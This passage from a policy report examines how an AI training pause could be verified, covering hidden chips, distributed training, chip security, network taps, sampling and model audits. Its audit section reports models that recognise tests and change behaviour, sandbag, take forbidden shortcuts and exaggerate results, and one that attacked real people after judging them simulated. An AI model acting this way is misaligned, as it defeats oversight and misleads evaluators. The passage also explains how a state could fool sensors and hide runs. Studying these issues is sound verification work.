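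Relying on that would be risky. The study uses experiments of at most 10^18 operations to estimate gains at 10^23, a hundred thousand times larger, and it leaves out improvements in data and post-training.

The worked example may also make the verifier's job look easier than it is, because it keeps the training time fixed. Even without algorithmic progress, a run that takes 100,000 chips 100 days would take 10,000 chips 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years. A cheater might have that much time during a long pause.

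Better chips would shorten the period further because they use less power for the same computation, and satellites detect heat while electricity records show power use. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. Combined with threefold annual algorithmic progress, this would cut the power needed by a factor of 4.8 each year, so a run that needed 100 megawatts would need only 10 after about a year and a half. But the cheat would have to obtain new chips, which an agreement could make difficult.

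### Splitting a training run between sites

A state with enough hidden chips might not have to wait for better algorithms. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each instead of one with 100,000. Each would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, so they could be too small for satellites to find reliably.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one developer coordinates chips at several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, from decentralised training, in which many independent parties contribute chips. A cheating state would need only distributed training, so it would not have to coordinate independent parties.

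The main technical obstacle is communication, because chips training the same model have to keep exchanging updates. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that the simplest method would take 5,000 years to train a large model over home internet connections. A technique called DiLoCo reduces the traffic by letting each site work alone for up to 500 steps before sharing its results.

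This makes training less efficient, and the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single site for the same result. By the same arithmetic, 20 sites would need about 1.8 times as much. That is more than the 30 percent extra cost in Scher and Thiergart's example, but a determined government could probably afford it.

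Large developers are making distributed training more practical. Google DeepMind (April 2026) described a system that trains models across distant sites using ordinary internet bandwidth, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation methods. It can also combine older and newer chips in one run, which would help a cheat whose hidden chips came from several sources.

Public projects that pool chips over the internet remain much smaller. At the end of 2025, the largest had used about a thousandth as much compute as leading models. Their scale had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI doubted that they could gather enough chips to catch up this decade. They have kept growing since. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) reported a run in March with 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes an early run with 100 billion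 parameters that reached roughly 65 percent of the speed of an equivalent data centre.

These projects show that the method works, but they are a poor guide to its limits for a government, which could buy or seize the chips it needed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the physical detectability of the largest training runs "could erode within a decade". A state that had already hidden 100,000 chips might be able to conceal such a run much sooner.

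### How far control of the chip supply helps

Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating on tracking chips, since a cheat needs chips before it can hide a data centre. The chip supply chain depends on a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them, and three companies make the high-speed memory the processors need.

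Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that five American technology companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that with so few owners, a government could easily track chip purchases even if the companies spread the chips over many sites.

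That is a good argument about a government regulating its own companies, but it is weaker when the government itself may be hiding the chips. A treaty would require the United States and China to check each other's records and factories, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the two countries would do this.

The growth of the chip supply is a strong reason to start registration early. If total capacity grows as fast as the quarterly additions to it, about 2.5-fold a year, the chips built so far will make up about 16 percent of the total in two years. Inspectors who registered every new chip from now on would cover the other 84 percent, even if they never found any of the existing chips. If they waited two years to begin, the unregistered stock would be about six times as large.

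But the first count would have to be almost complete. Missing 1 percent of 20 million H100-equivalents would leave 200,000 unregistered, and inspectors would have to find more than 99.95 percent to leave fewer than 10,000. Any they missed would become more useful as algorithms improved. At the threefold rate, 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents could do after two years what 90,000 could do at the start.

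MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that early registration would leave few chips to hide, and that a violator would need tens of thousands of sites if each were small enough to escape the registration rules. Technicians would have to visit every site, and any of them might report the violation. This is convincing for a network of tiny sites, but 20 sites with 5,000 chips each would involve far fewer people.

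Another reply is that the most capable models may still need the largest sites. Developers with more chips can use better algorithms too, so they should stay ahead of a small hidden project. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known data centre has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 150 times the size at which satellite detection becomes doubtful. If the aim is to stop a rival from taking the lead, a small secret site matters less while larger, monitored projects continue.

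The reply is much weaker if an agreement stops all large training runs, because the hidden project would advance while the leaders did not. It also doesn't help when a capability is dangerous in itself. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon remains dangerous even if other people have better models.

Baker and colleagues accept that an agreement probably cannot keep a particular capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities become cheap. If the defences took longer to prepare, states could restrict chip production and perhaps the expensive experiments that lead to better algorithms. Baker and colleagues describe this as costly, but it would slow both the growth in the number of chips and the decline in the compute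 needed for a violation.

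## Hardware that monitors AI chips, and how soon it could be ready

Chip counts and electricity records can't show what a data centre's chips are working on. To find that out, a verifier needs some view of the computation itself that doesn't expose the prover's secrets.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each could verify compliance by itself if complete, and several together would cover one another's weaknesses. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, network taps that copy data passing between chips, and analog sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowing, interviews and espionage, which depend on people. The analysis covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

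### Security features inside the chips

The most precise records would come from the AI chips themselves. Many chips already have a feature called secure boot, which stops them from running unapproved system software. Approved software could make a chip sign a certificate for every job, recording which code and data produced which model. The chip would also keep a running count of its certificates, so that the prover could not delete one without the verifier noticing. Another feature, Confidential Computing, would let the verifier test the prover's model without either side seeing the other's secrets.

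Parts of the technology for monitoring AI chips already exist. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic.

But an ordinary customer can usually trust the company that made the chip, whereas under a treaty the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the data centre's owner and their government might all be working together to deceive the verifier. Such features have a poor record even against much weaker opponents. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its and AMD's security technologies.

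Researchers still have to invent software that can locate a model and its training data inside a running chip when the party being inspected has disguised them. They also need a reliable way to check that a finished chip matches its published design. Laboratories can already strip a chip layer by layer and scan it with an electron microscope, but modern chips have up to 100 layers, and the process destroys the chip. Once researchers have solved both problems, the companies that design leading chips would have to adopt security circuits that outsiders had examined.

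Nobody can add these circuits to an installed chip. A software update can fix some flaws, but a flaw in the circuits stays until the owner replaces the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At that price, replacing all of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips would cost about $600 billion. The existing features may be secure enough to avoid this expense, but nobody has shown that they are.

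### Network taps

A network tap copies the data moving along a link. The verifier can compare a sample of that data with what the declared job should have produced. For example, if an operator says a cluster is only serving a chatbot, its chips should not be exchanging the updates that training requires.

The data a tap can capture depends on where it is installed. Links between individual chips carry about a terabyte per second and use designs that companies keep secret, and manufacturers package the chips together with their memory. Tapping these links would require redesigning the hardware around the chip. Links between servers carry roughly a tenth as much data and follow more open standards, so engineers could fit taps to existing machines. Those taps would miss data sent between chips inside the same server. Even at this lower rate, a tap that kept everything would fill a one-terabyte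 drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to keep a random sample or process the data as it passes.

The main thing missing is software that can use these records to establish that the cluster ran the declared job and nothing else. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Encryption makes it harder because the prover would have to either give its keys to a protected checking system or leave the traffic unencrypted.

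### Analog sensors

Sensors can measure a chip's power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. The verifier uses these measurements to estimate the total compute that the declared jobs must account for, while separate, trusted chips rerun samples of those jobs.

A chip's power draw doesn't reliably show how many operations it is performing. Depending on the job and how well the code is written, a chip may use less than 1 percent of its theoretical capacity or around 90 percent. Baker and colleagues give a simplified example of how a cheat could exploit this. Suppose the sensor readings from one server are consistent with either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, while those from another are consistent with 200 of A or 100 of B. The owner runs B on the first server and A on the second, for a total of 400 operations, but declares the reverse, which adds up to only 200 and leaves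 half of the work unreported. The verifier could respond by accepting only declarations that use the servers efficiently, but it would need good models of how each kind of job behaves on each kind of chip. Those models don't exist yet, and neither do reliable tests for code and data designed to fool the reruns.

Sensors are the easiest of the three technical layers to add to installed machines. The most precise version requires one sensor per chip, which means millions of devices. One per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

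That loss of accuracy matters more as algorithms improve. If the verifier's estimate for a data centre with 100,000 chips could be wrong by 5 percent, the owner could secretly use 5,000 of them, and those chips could do more every year. Baker and colleagues therefore expect taps and sensors to be most useful in the early stages of an agreement, when a small amount of undeclared computing is less dangerous.

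### Relying on people in the meantime

Governments could start using the personnel-based layers with much less preparation, because regulators and intelligence agencies have long experience with all three. Large AI projects also involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254.

A whistleblower programme would need more than a telephone line, because a government hiding a violation may be watching its researchers' computers and homes. Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees regularly visit an office that the verifier has secured. If every visit lasts the same time, the employer can't tell who reported something. Employees could also read the declarations about their own work and tell the verifier whether they are true.

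Such programmes would also help protect the technical layers, because planting a flaw in a chip's design would normally require several people at the manufacturer to approve the change, and any of them might report it.

Nobody knows how well this would work against a determined state. Such a state could assign the forbidden project to a few loyal people and keep them under surveillance, and it would need fewer of them as AI took over more of the research. People can provide some assurance from the first day of an agreement, but a government that relied on them alone for years would be taking a considerable risk.

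### Which mechanisms are ready

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorted 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing limits into four groups: deployable now, near-term, needing research and development, and speculative. It also rated how well each would suit domestic regulation, an agreement between two states, a multilateral treaty and voluntary self-regulation.

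The mechanisms that work now are mostly suited to a government regulating companies on its own territory. Six others form the core of the paper's proposal for verifying a treaty. Physical inspection is ready, and controls on the supply of chipmaking equipment are at least partly in place. The remaining four all need research:

- a meter inside the chip that counts its operations
- a cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model
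- a separate processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, that records what the chip does
- an off-switch built into the chip

Some of the deployable tools have passed only easy tests. Software has identified AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, but only in cloud data centres where nobody was trying to hide anything. The paper found no systematic test against operators who disguise their computing jobs, and no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone.

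These ratings are one author's reading of the public literature, and they use the more conservative source where sources disagree. Chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. Still, the pattern in the ratings is plausible, because a treaty needs mechanisms that work even when a hostile government physically holds the chips.

For mechanisms built into chips, the paper uses an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the new chips would take about four more years to become widespread. If development began in January 2027, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, well after the 2028 date that laboratory leaders give for automated AI research. Governments also face a second deadline, because they can impose new features on the world's AI chips only while a few companies make nearly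 all of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that this leverage could weaken sometime between about 2032 and 2036.

### A design for chips already in use

About half or more of that delay comes from waiting for new chips to replace old ones, so a system that works with installed chips could be ready much sooner. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, MIRI working draft, 2026) proposes one that engineers could in principle build from parts already on sale. The design assumes the worst case, in which the prover's government and companies are all cheating together and the verifier wants to steal the prover's secrets.

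The system depends on a hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Any change to the data produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the data. Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot in a monitored data centre:

1. The question and the answer pass through a tap on the link into a group of servers. The tap calculates hashes of all the traffic without interpreting it.
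2. Both the prover and the verifier receive the hashes. The prover keeps the original data and a list of what it says the data contains. It can't rewrite the data later, because the new version would not match the hashes.
3. At some later time, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and challenges the prover to account for them.
4. The prover enters the matching data into a sealed computing environment inside its own site.
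5. At least three separate sets of computers examine the data there. The prover trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each checks the data against the hashes, runs the computation again and tests whether it broke a rule.
6. If the three agree, a very short verdict goes to both sides.

A prover that can't produce matching data fails the challenge. If a rerun produces a different result from the original, or the three sets of computers disagree, the parties investigate.

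An AI chip's results are hard to reproduce exactly because the chip rounds numbers as it adds them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Cankaya proposes that the prover record the details that determine the order, such as its software versions and how many requests the chips processed together. This has worked on a small model with four billion parameters, but the software that reproduces the arithmetic still needs to be made fast.

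#### Avoiding chips that both sides must trust

Other designers have hoped to make a processor that both states could trust, but Cankaya urges researchers to give this goal a much lower priority. One team showed that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon. This adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it. Nuclear arms control specialists have also spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

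In Cankaya's design, each state has to trust only its own processors. The parts that both must trust are simple optical ones, such as a fibre splitter, which is two strands of glass fused together so that the same light reaches both parties. An inspector can examine the splitter under a microscope. The prover uses its copy of the signal to recalculate every hash and confirm that the verifier's tap has sent nothing but those hashes.

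This seems more promising than a mutually trusted chip, at least for an agreement that has to take effect soon. But it replaces one hard problem with several smaller ones, since the sealed environment, the cables and the power supply must all be protected from both parties.

#### Deployment in weeks or months

Cankaya wants states to be able to deploy the system in weeks or months, and expects them to accept it only if it costs less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors. The timescale is a design requirement, not a forecast, and some parts are unfinished. For instance, the system needs a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic. The most advanced one Cankaya knows of is a reprogrammed commercial switch, and nobody has yet built a version with its functions fixed in hardware, which would be harder to hack.

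The system could also be ready to check how a state uses finished models before it can check the training runs that many draft agreements would restrict. A few hundred chips can run a finished model for customers as a self-contained group, so the taps need to cover only the links into and out of that group. Training may use a whole cluster at once, in which case the verifier would have to treat the entire cluster as one group or tap the very fast links inside it. Engineers have not yet established that simple fibre splitters work on those links under realistic conditions.

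Cankaya's largest omission is hidden data centres. A tap can't record anything at a site where nobody has installed one, so the system would have to operate alongside the chip registries and searches for hidden capacity that compute accounting requires. Cankaya also leaves out how inspectors would install the equipment securely and what an investigation would involve. The investigation process could decide whether an agreement survives, because a hash mismatch looks the same whether the prover cheated, the software has a bug or a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory.

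### How much random checks can catch

Rerunning everything would be far too expensive, so the system depends on random samples. If the verifier checks a fraction *f* of all workloads, the chance that it catches at least one of *k* illicit ones is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. For a verifier that checks 0.1 percent, or one in a thousand:

| Illicit workloads | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
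| 300 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

Such a small sample can be useful because a single detection is enough to expose a cheat. Recording work in small pieces makes detection more likely. The verifier has a one-in-a-thousand chance of selecting an illicit training run recorded as one workload, but a 95 percent chance of selecting at least one step if the same run is recorded as 3,000 steps.

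The formula holds only if the prover can't predict which workloads the verifier will choose, the taps record every illicit workload, and the checking software recognises each one it examines. If the software recognised only half of them, the chance of catching at least one of 3,000 illicit workloads would fall to 78 percent. The chance would be zero if the prover ran all of them on chips without taps.

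Cankaya also works through an example with 200,000 chips that handle 17 billion requests a day. If about 11,000 random checks in a day find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the requests broke the rules. That still allows nearly five million illicit requests, which would occupy only about 56 of the 200,000 chips if they were of average size.

The example uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that shows a computation is correct without revealing the data and could eventually make the sealed environment unnecessary. At present, one proof for a model with 13 billion parameters takes a chip about 13 minutes, so 11,000 proofs a day would need about 100 chips running continuously. Larger models would need more chip time, and no one has yet solved how to combine these proofs with an exact reproduction of the chips' rounding. Even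 so, the amount of computation needed for sampling looks manageable. It is more doubtful that the taps will record everything and that software will recognise a violation.

### The first pilots

Two organisations have begun testing parts of such a system on real machines, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, uses a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a method that reruns a model's work and allows for small rounding differences.

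Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a testbed with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its results even when they are negative. This is a good arrangement because a company that tests its own security product has an interest in a favourable result.

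Amodo describes how the pilots work but gives no detection rates or other results for either. The firm has published some work on individual components, including a comparison of tap designs and a first experiment with memory wipes. In a memory wipe, the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then requests pieces from unpredictable positions. If the machine returns them correctly and quickly enough, it has no room left for a hidden model. Cankaya describes Amodo's experiments as early-stage and estimates that wiping the main memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes and wiping their disks hours.

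Testing on a single rack is enough to find out whether taps and reruns work together, but not how they would perform on a training run that uses 100,000 chips.

### Inventing, testing, manufacturing and installing

Baker and colleagues recommend developing and piloting the devices, then having the best available red teams attack them, and only then manufacturing them in large numbers. Forecasts that give a single number of years usually don't show how different these stages are.

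The invention stage has had very little funding. Philanthropists granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one family of monitoring devices, and Baker and colleagues expected another $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025. They judged that most of the technical problems they identified were getting little or no attention in early 2025. More money could probably speed up this stage considerably, because much of the remaining work is ordinary engineering that several teams could do in parallel.

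Testing may be harder to speed up. A state that plans to cheat can build a copy of the monitoring system and practise on it in secret until it finds an attack that works reliably. The red teams have to find that attack first, and nobody can predict how long that will take. Neither the estimate of 18 months to four years for features inside chips nor the goal of deploying taps in weeks or months includes separate time for this testing. A government in a hurry might manufacture the devices before the red teams have finished. If the teams then found a flaw in the circuits, the government might have to replace every installed device.

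Manufacturing and installation time depends mostly on how many devices the system requires. One sensor for every frontier AI chip would mean about 20 million sensors. If the verifier grouped the chips in sets of 200 and tapped only the links into and out of each group, there would be 100,000 groups, each needing perhaps a few taps. Companies already make taps for other purposes, and Frankfurt's stock exchange used 60 devices to record its trading traffic. An order for a few hundred thousand taps would be a big increase for this industry, but a much smaller job than replacing the chips.

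An agreement can start before all the stages are finished. Because the hashes would reveal any later change to the record, a verifier could install taps early and examine the traffic years later with better software. A party that cheated would then have to disguise its work well enough to fool software that didn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that the parties store code and data securely until methods for checking them improve.

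This would suit a commit-now, verify-later agreement, because the parties could start recording in the first year and finish the checking software in, say, the third. The taps would have to be reliable from the start, since nobody can recover traffic that a faulty tap missed, and the prover would have to store its data for years or be able to reproduce it. The delay also limits what the method can prevent. If a state secretly automated its AI research in 2028 and the verifier discovered this in 2030, the state would already have had two years to use the results.

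## Model audits and the difficulty of measuring new models

Network taps and reruns can confirm that a data centre did the work its owner declared, but they can't show whether the resulting model is dangerous. An agreement that limits what models can do, as well as how much compute goes into them, also needs model audits.

An auditor has to establish that the tested model is the one people use, that the test was run honestly, and that the result shows what the model can or will do. Secure hardware can help with the first two but not with interpreting the result, which is most of the difficulty.

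### What secure hardware can prove

A state might try to pass an inspection by submitting a weaker model than the one it uses. To prevent this, MIRI suggests testing models in a sealed computing environment that runs only code both sides have approved. The verifier could also require proof that the tested model matches the one in use, for instance by comparing hashes of their parameters.

The sealed environment would protect each side's secrets and stop the prover from editing the answers. MIRI expects simple versions to be available soon, although existing AI chips may not be secure enough to resist a government.

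Matching a model's parameters wouldn't fully establish what it can do, because a model can do more when its owner gives it better software tools. Every update also changes the hash of the parameters, so a state that often updated its models would need frequent inspections.

Even perfect verification hardware would prove only that a particular model gave particular answers to particular questions. If the model completes a dangerous task, the auditor knows that it can. If it fails, the task may be too hard for it, or the auditor may have given it poor instructions or too little time. The model may also have underperformed deliberately, whether or not its developer wanted it to. This makes an agreement on capabilities hard to verify, because a state complies by showing that its model can't do something.

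Some audits try to predict what a model will do, for example whether it will follow its instructions when nobody is watching. A sealed computer would accurately record the model's behaviour during the test, but the model might behave differently outside it.

### Why tests are quickly outgrown

Once models pass nearly all of a test's tasks, the test can't show how much better the next model is, and this can happen quickly. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time-horizon measure took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a larger set of tasks, but even that set had relatively few that the latest models couldn't complete.

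If the longest tasks in a new test are eight times as long as the current time horizon, and horizons double every 3.6 months, models will complete half of those tasks after about 11 months. Evaluators would need a replacement ready by then, and long tasks take a lot of work to prepare. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of specialist work, or more than a year and a half for one full-time person.

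In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that AI capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. They had added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that require judgment. But Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the human times for the new set are mostly estimates. These times can greatly affect the result. When ErnestScribbler accounted for people's failed attempts, the models' time horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the estimated doubling time.

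Open-ended work is even harder to score because no computer can check the answer. When models designed new AI evaluations for METR, its staff had to judge each design themselves. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR has too few tasks of this kind to predict how fast this improvement will continue. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

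Tests with checkable answers can also make models look better than they are. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole. A test can therefore overstate how useful a model is for office work and still miss its progress on the hardest problems.

METR's update covers public models and tasks related to AI research. An inspector would also want to test unreleased models and look for other dangers, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons.

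Showing that a model rarely fails takes many tests. To be 95 percent confident that a model misbehaves in less than one case in 100, an auditor needs about 300 independent tests with no failures. For one case in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000. Running that many tests is manageable for short questions but extremely expensive for tasks that take days. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

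### When models recognise a test

That assumption is becoming harder to defend. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

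This figure is high, but a model can consider that it is being tested without believing it, and the figure doesn't show whether the model's behaviour changed. It also comes from the institute's own tests, which may look more artificial than a customer's work. It would be most useful to compare the figure with how often the same model suspects a test during ordinary use. If that rate were nearly as high, the suspicion might make little difference to how well the tests predict the model's behaviour.

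Anthropic's audit tried to detect when a model's awareness of being tested influenced what it did. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

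*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gives more direct evidence on a closely related model. The experiment used a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took it in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a sentence announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent.

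The experiment took only a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Telling a model that it is being tested also doesn't show whether it would notice unaided. Still, Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, and peralice found it about as prone as Opus 5.5 to exaggerating its results. If that pattern holds, an inspector who relied on obvious traps would judge the model much too favourably.

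Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. During a UK AISI hacking evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

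The investigation found similar results in models from other developers, although its own experiments were simulated. It recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to treat the scenario as unreal. This is sensible because a model that makes this mistake in a test can make it elsewhere. But it means auditors can't correct for test awareness by assuming that models are always more dangerous than they look.

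Auditors can make their tests more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) points out that inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from software tools can reveal to a model that it is being tested. OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, where they do real work, and uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour.

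Another method is to read a model's reasoning, the text it produces while working on a problem. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. METR also gained confidence from OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about the evaluation.

Both kinds of evidence could become less useful. A model may stop writing its reasoning in text that people can follow, and a checklist is only as reliable as the developer who fills it in. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts and identifies more than 20 ways in which oversight could deteriorate. The experts disagreed about whether staged tests of misbehaviour provide meaningful evidence. The report concludes that existing methods largely work well for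 today's systems, but it doesn't expect newer methods to be mature enough to replace those that fail.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Testing a finished model also misses dangers that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Other risks depend on the company's practices, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, therefore wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

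In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to such access. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. The six evaluators received company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto the team's reports.

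OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the general terms, though the details vary considerably. Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Evaluator and company | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and safety practices | Six staff with employee-like access | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
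| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training records and researchers | Two reports, with possible redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | Subject to OpenAI's general terms |
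| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one internal model | One report, with possible redactions and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Researchers who analyse the models' internal workings | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

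The evaluators can at least tell readers when evidence is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo can't publish what it learns only from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but if OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI turned down.

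OpenAI's arrangements are more limited than Anthropic's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them but argues they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether they can see more. However, Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, and an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

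METR's work at Anthropic shows that private access can reveal details missing from public statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the document put the central estimate just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement wasn't false, but outsiders couldn't have known how close the estimate was to two.

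The same work shows the limits of access. Anthropic's redactions kept most of the best evidence from the public, but METR was free to say so and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who had seen everything remained quite uncertain.

### Applying these methods to a rival state

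Some of these practices could work in a treaty, even if the inspectors don't trust the people they inspect. Inspectors could examine specific claims, as Apollo does when it asks whether training rewarded attempts to undermine safeguards. They could also report every refusal of access and give an unredacted report to a joint body while publishing a shorter version.

A company that invites evaluators usually has some interest in learning about its own risks. MIRI notes that domestic companies tend to be less adversarial than rival states and less willing to break the law. By contrast, a state trying to keep a model below an agreed limit would benefit from a low score, and its officials could coordinate deception across laboratories and ministries. That state's formal confirmation may be no more reliable than its original promise.

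Confidentiality would be even harder to manage. Anthropic's redactions were meant to keep useful information from competitors, and in an agreement between the United States and China, the inspectors would work for a competitor. The prover would probably insist on withholding much more than Anthropic did, from the inspectors as well as the public.

A sealed environment could protect some secrets, but it would restrict how inspectors work. Skilled evaluators change their questions as they learn about a model. MIRI's design, however, would allow only code that both sides had approved. If the prover had to approve every new test, it could see what the inspectors suspected and delay them. The two sides could approve a flexible set of testing tools in advance, but they would have to make sure the tools couldn't extract the model or other secrets.

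Audits also depend on the search for hidden capacity, because inspectors can't test a model that a state keeps at an undeclared site.

An audit between rivals would often be most useful when it produced a positive finding, such as a model completing a task that the agreement forbids. A clean result would be weaker evidence, particularly if the prover had chosen the model, the inspectors and the conditions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even cooperative arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. These problems would be worse under a treaty unless it gave inspectors firm rights.

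### Whether evaluation could catch up

In March 2026, MIRI wrote that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, but that evaluations "might be able to catch up" if an international agreement slowed progress at the frontier. This is plausible for the problems caused by speed. If an agreement slowed the doubling of time horizons from every 3.6 months to every 7.2, the test that stayed useful for 11 months would stay useful for almost 22. Evaluators would have longer to build tasks, time people on them and study each model before the next one arrived.

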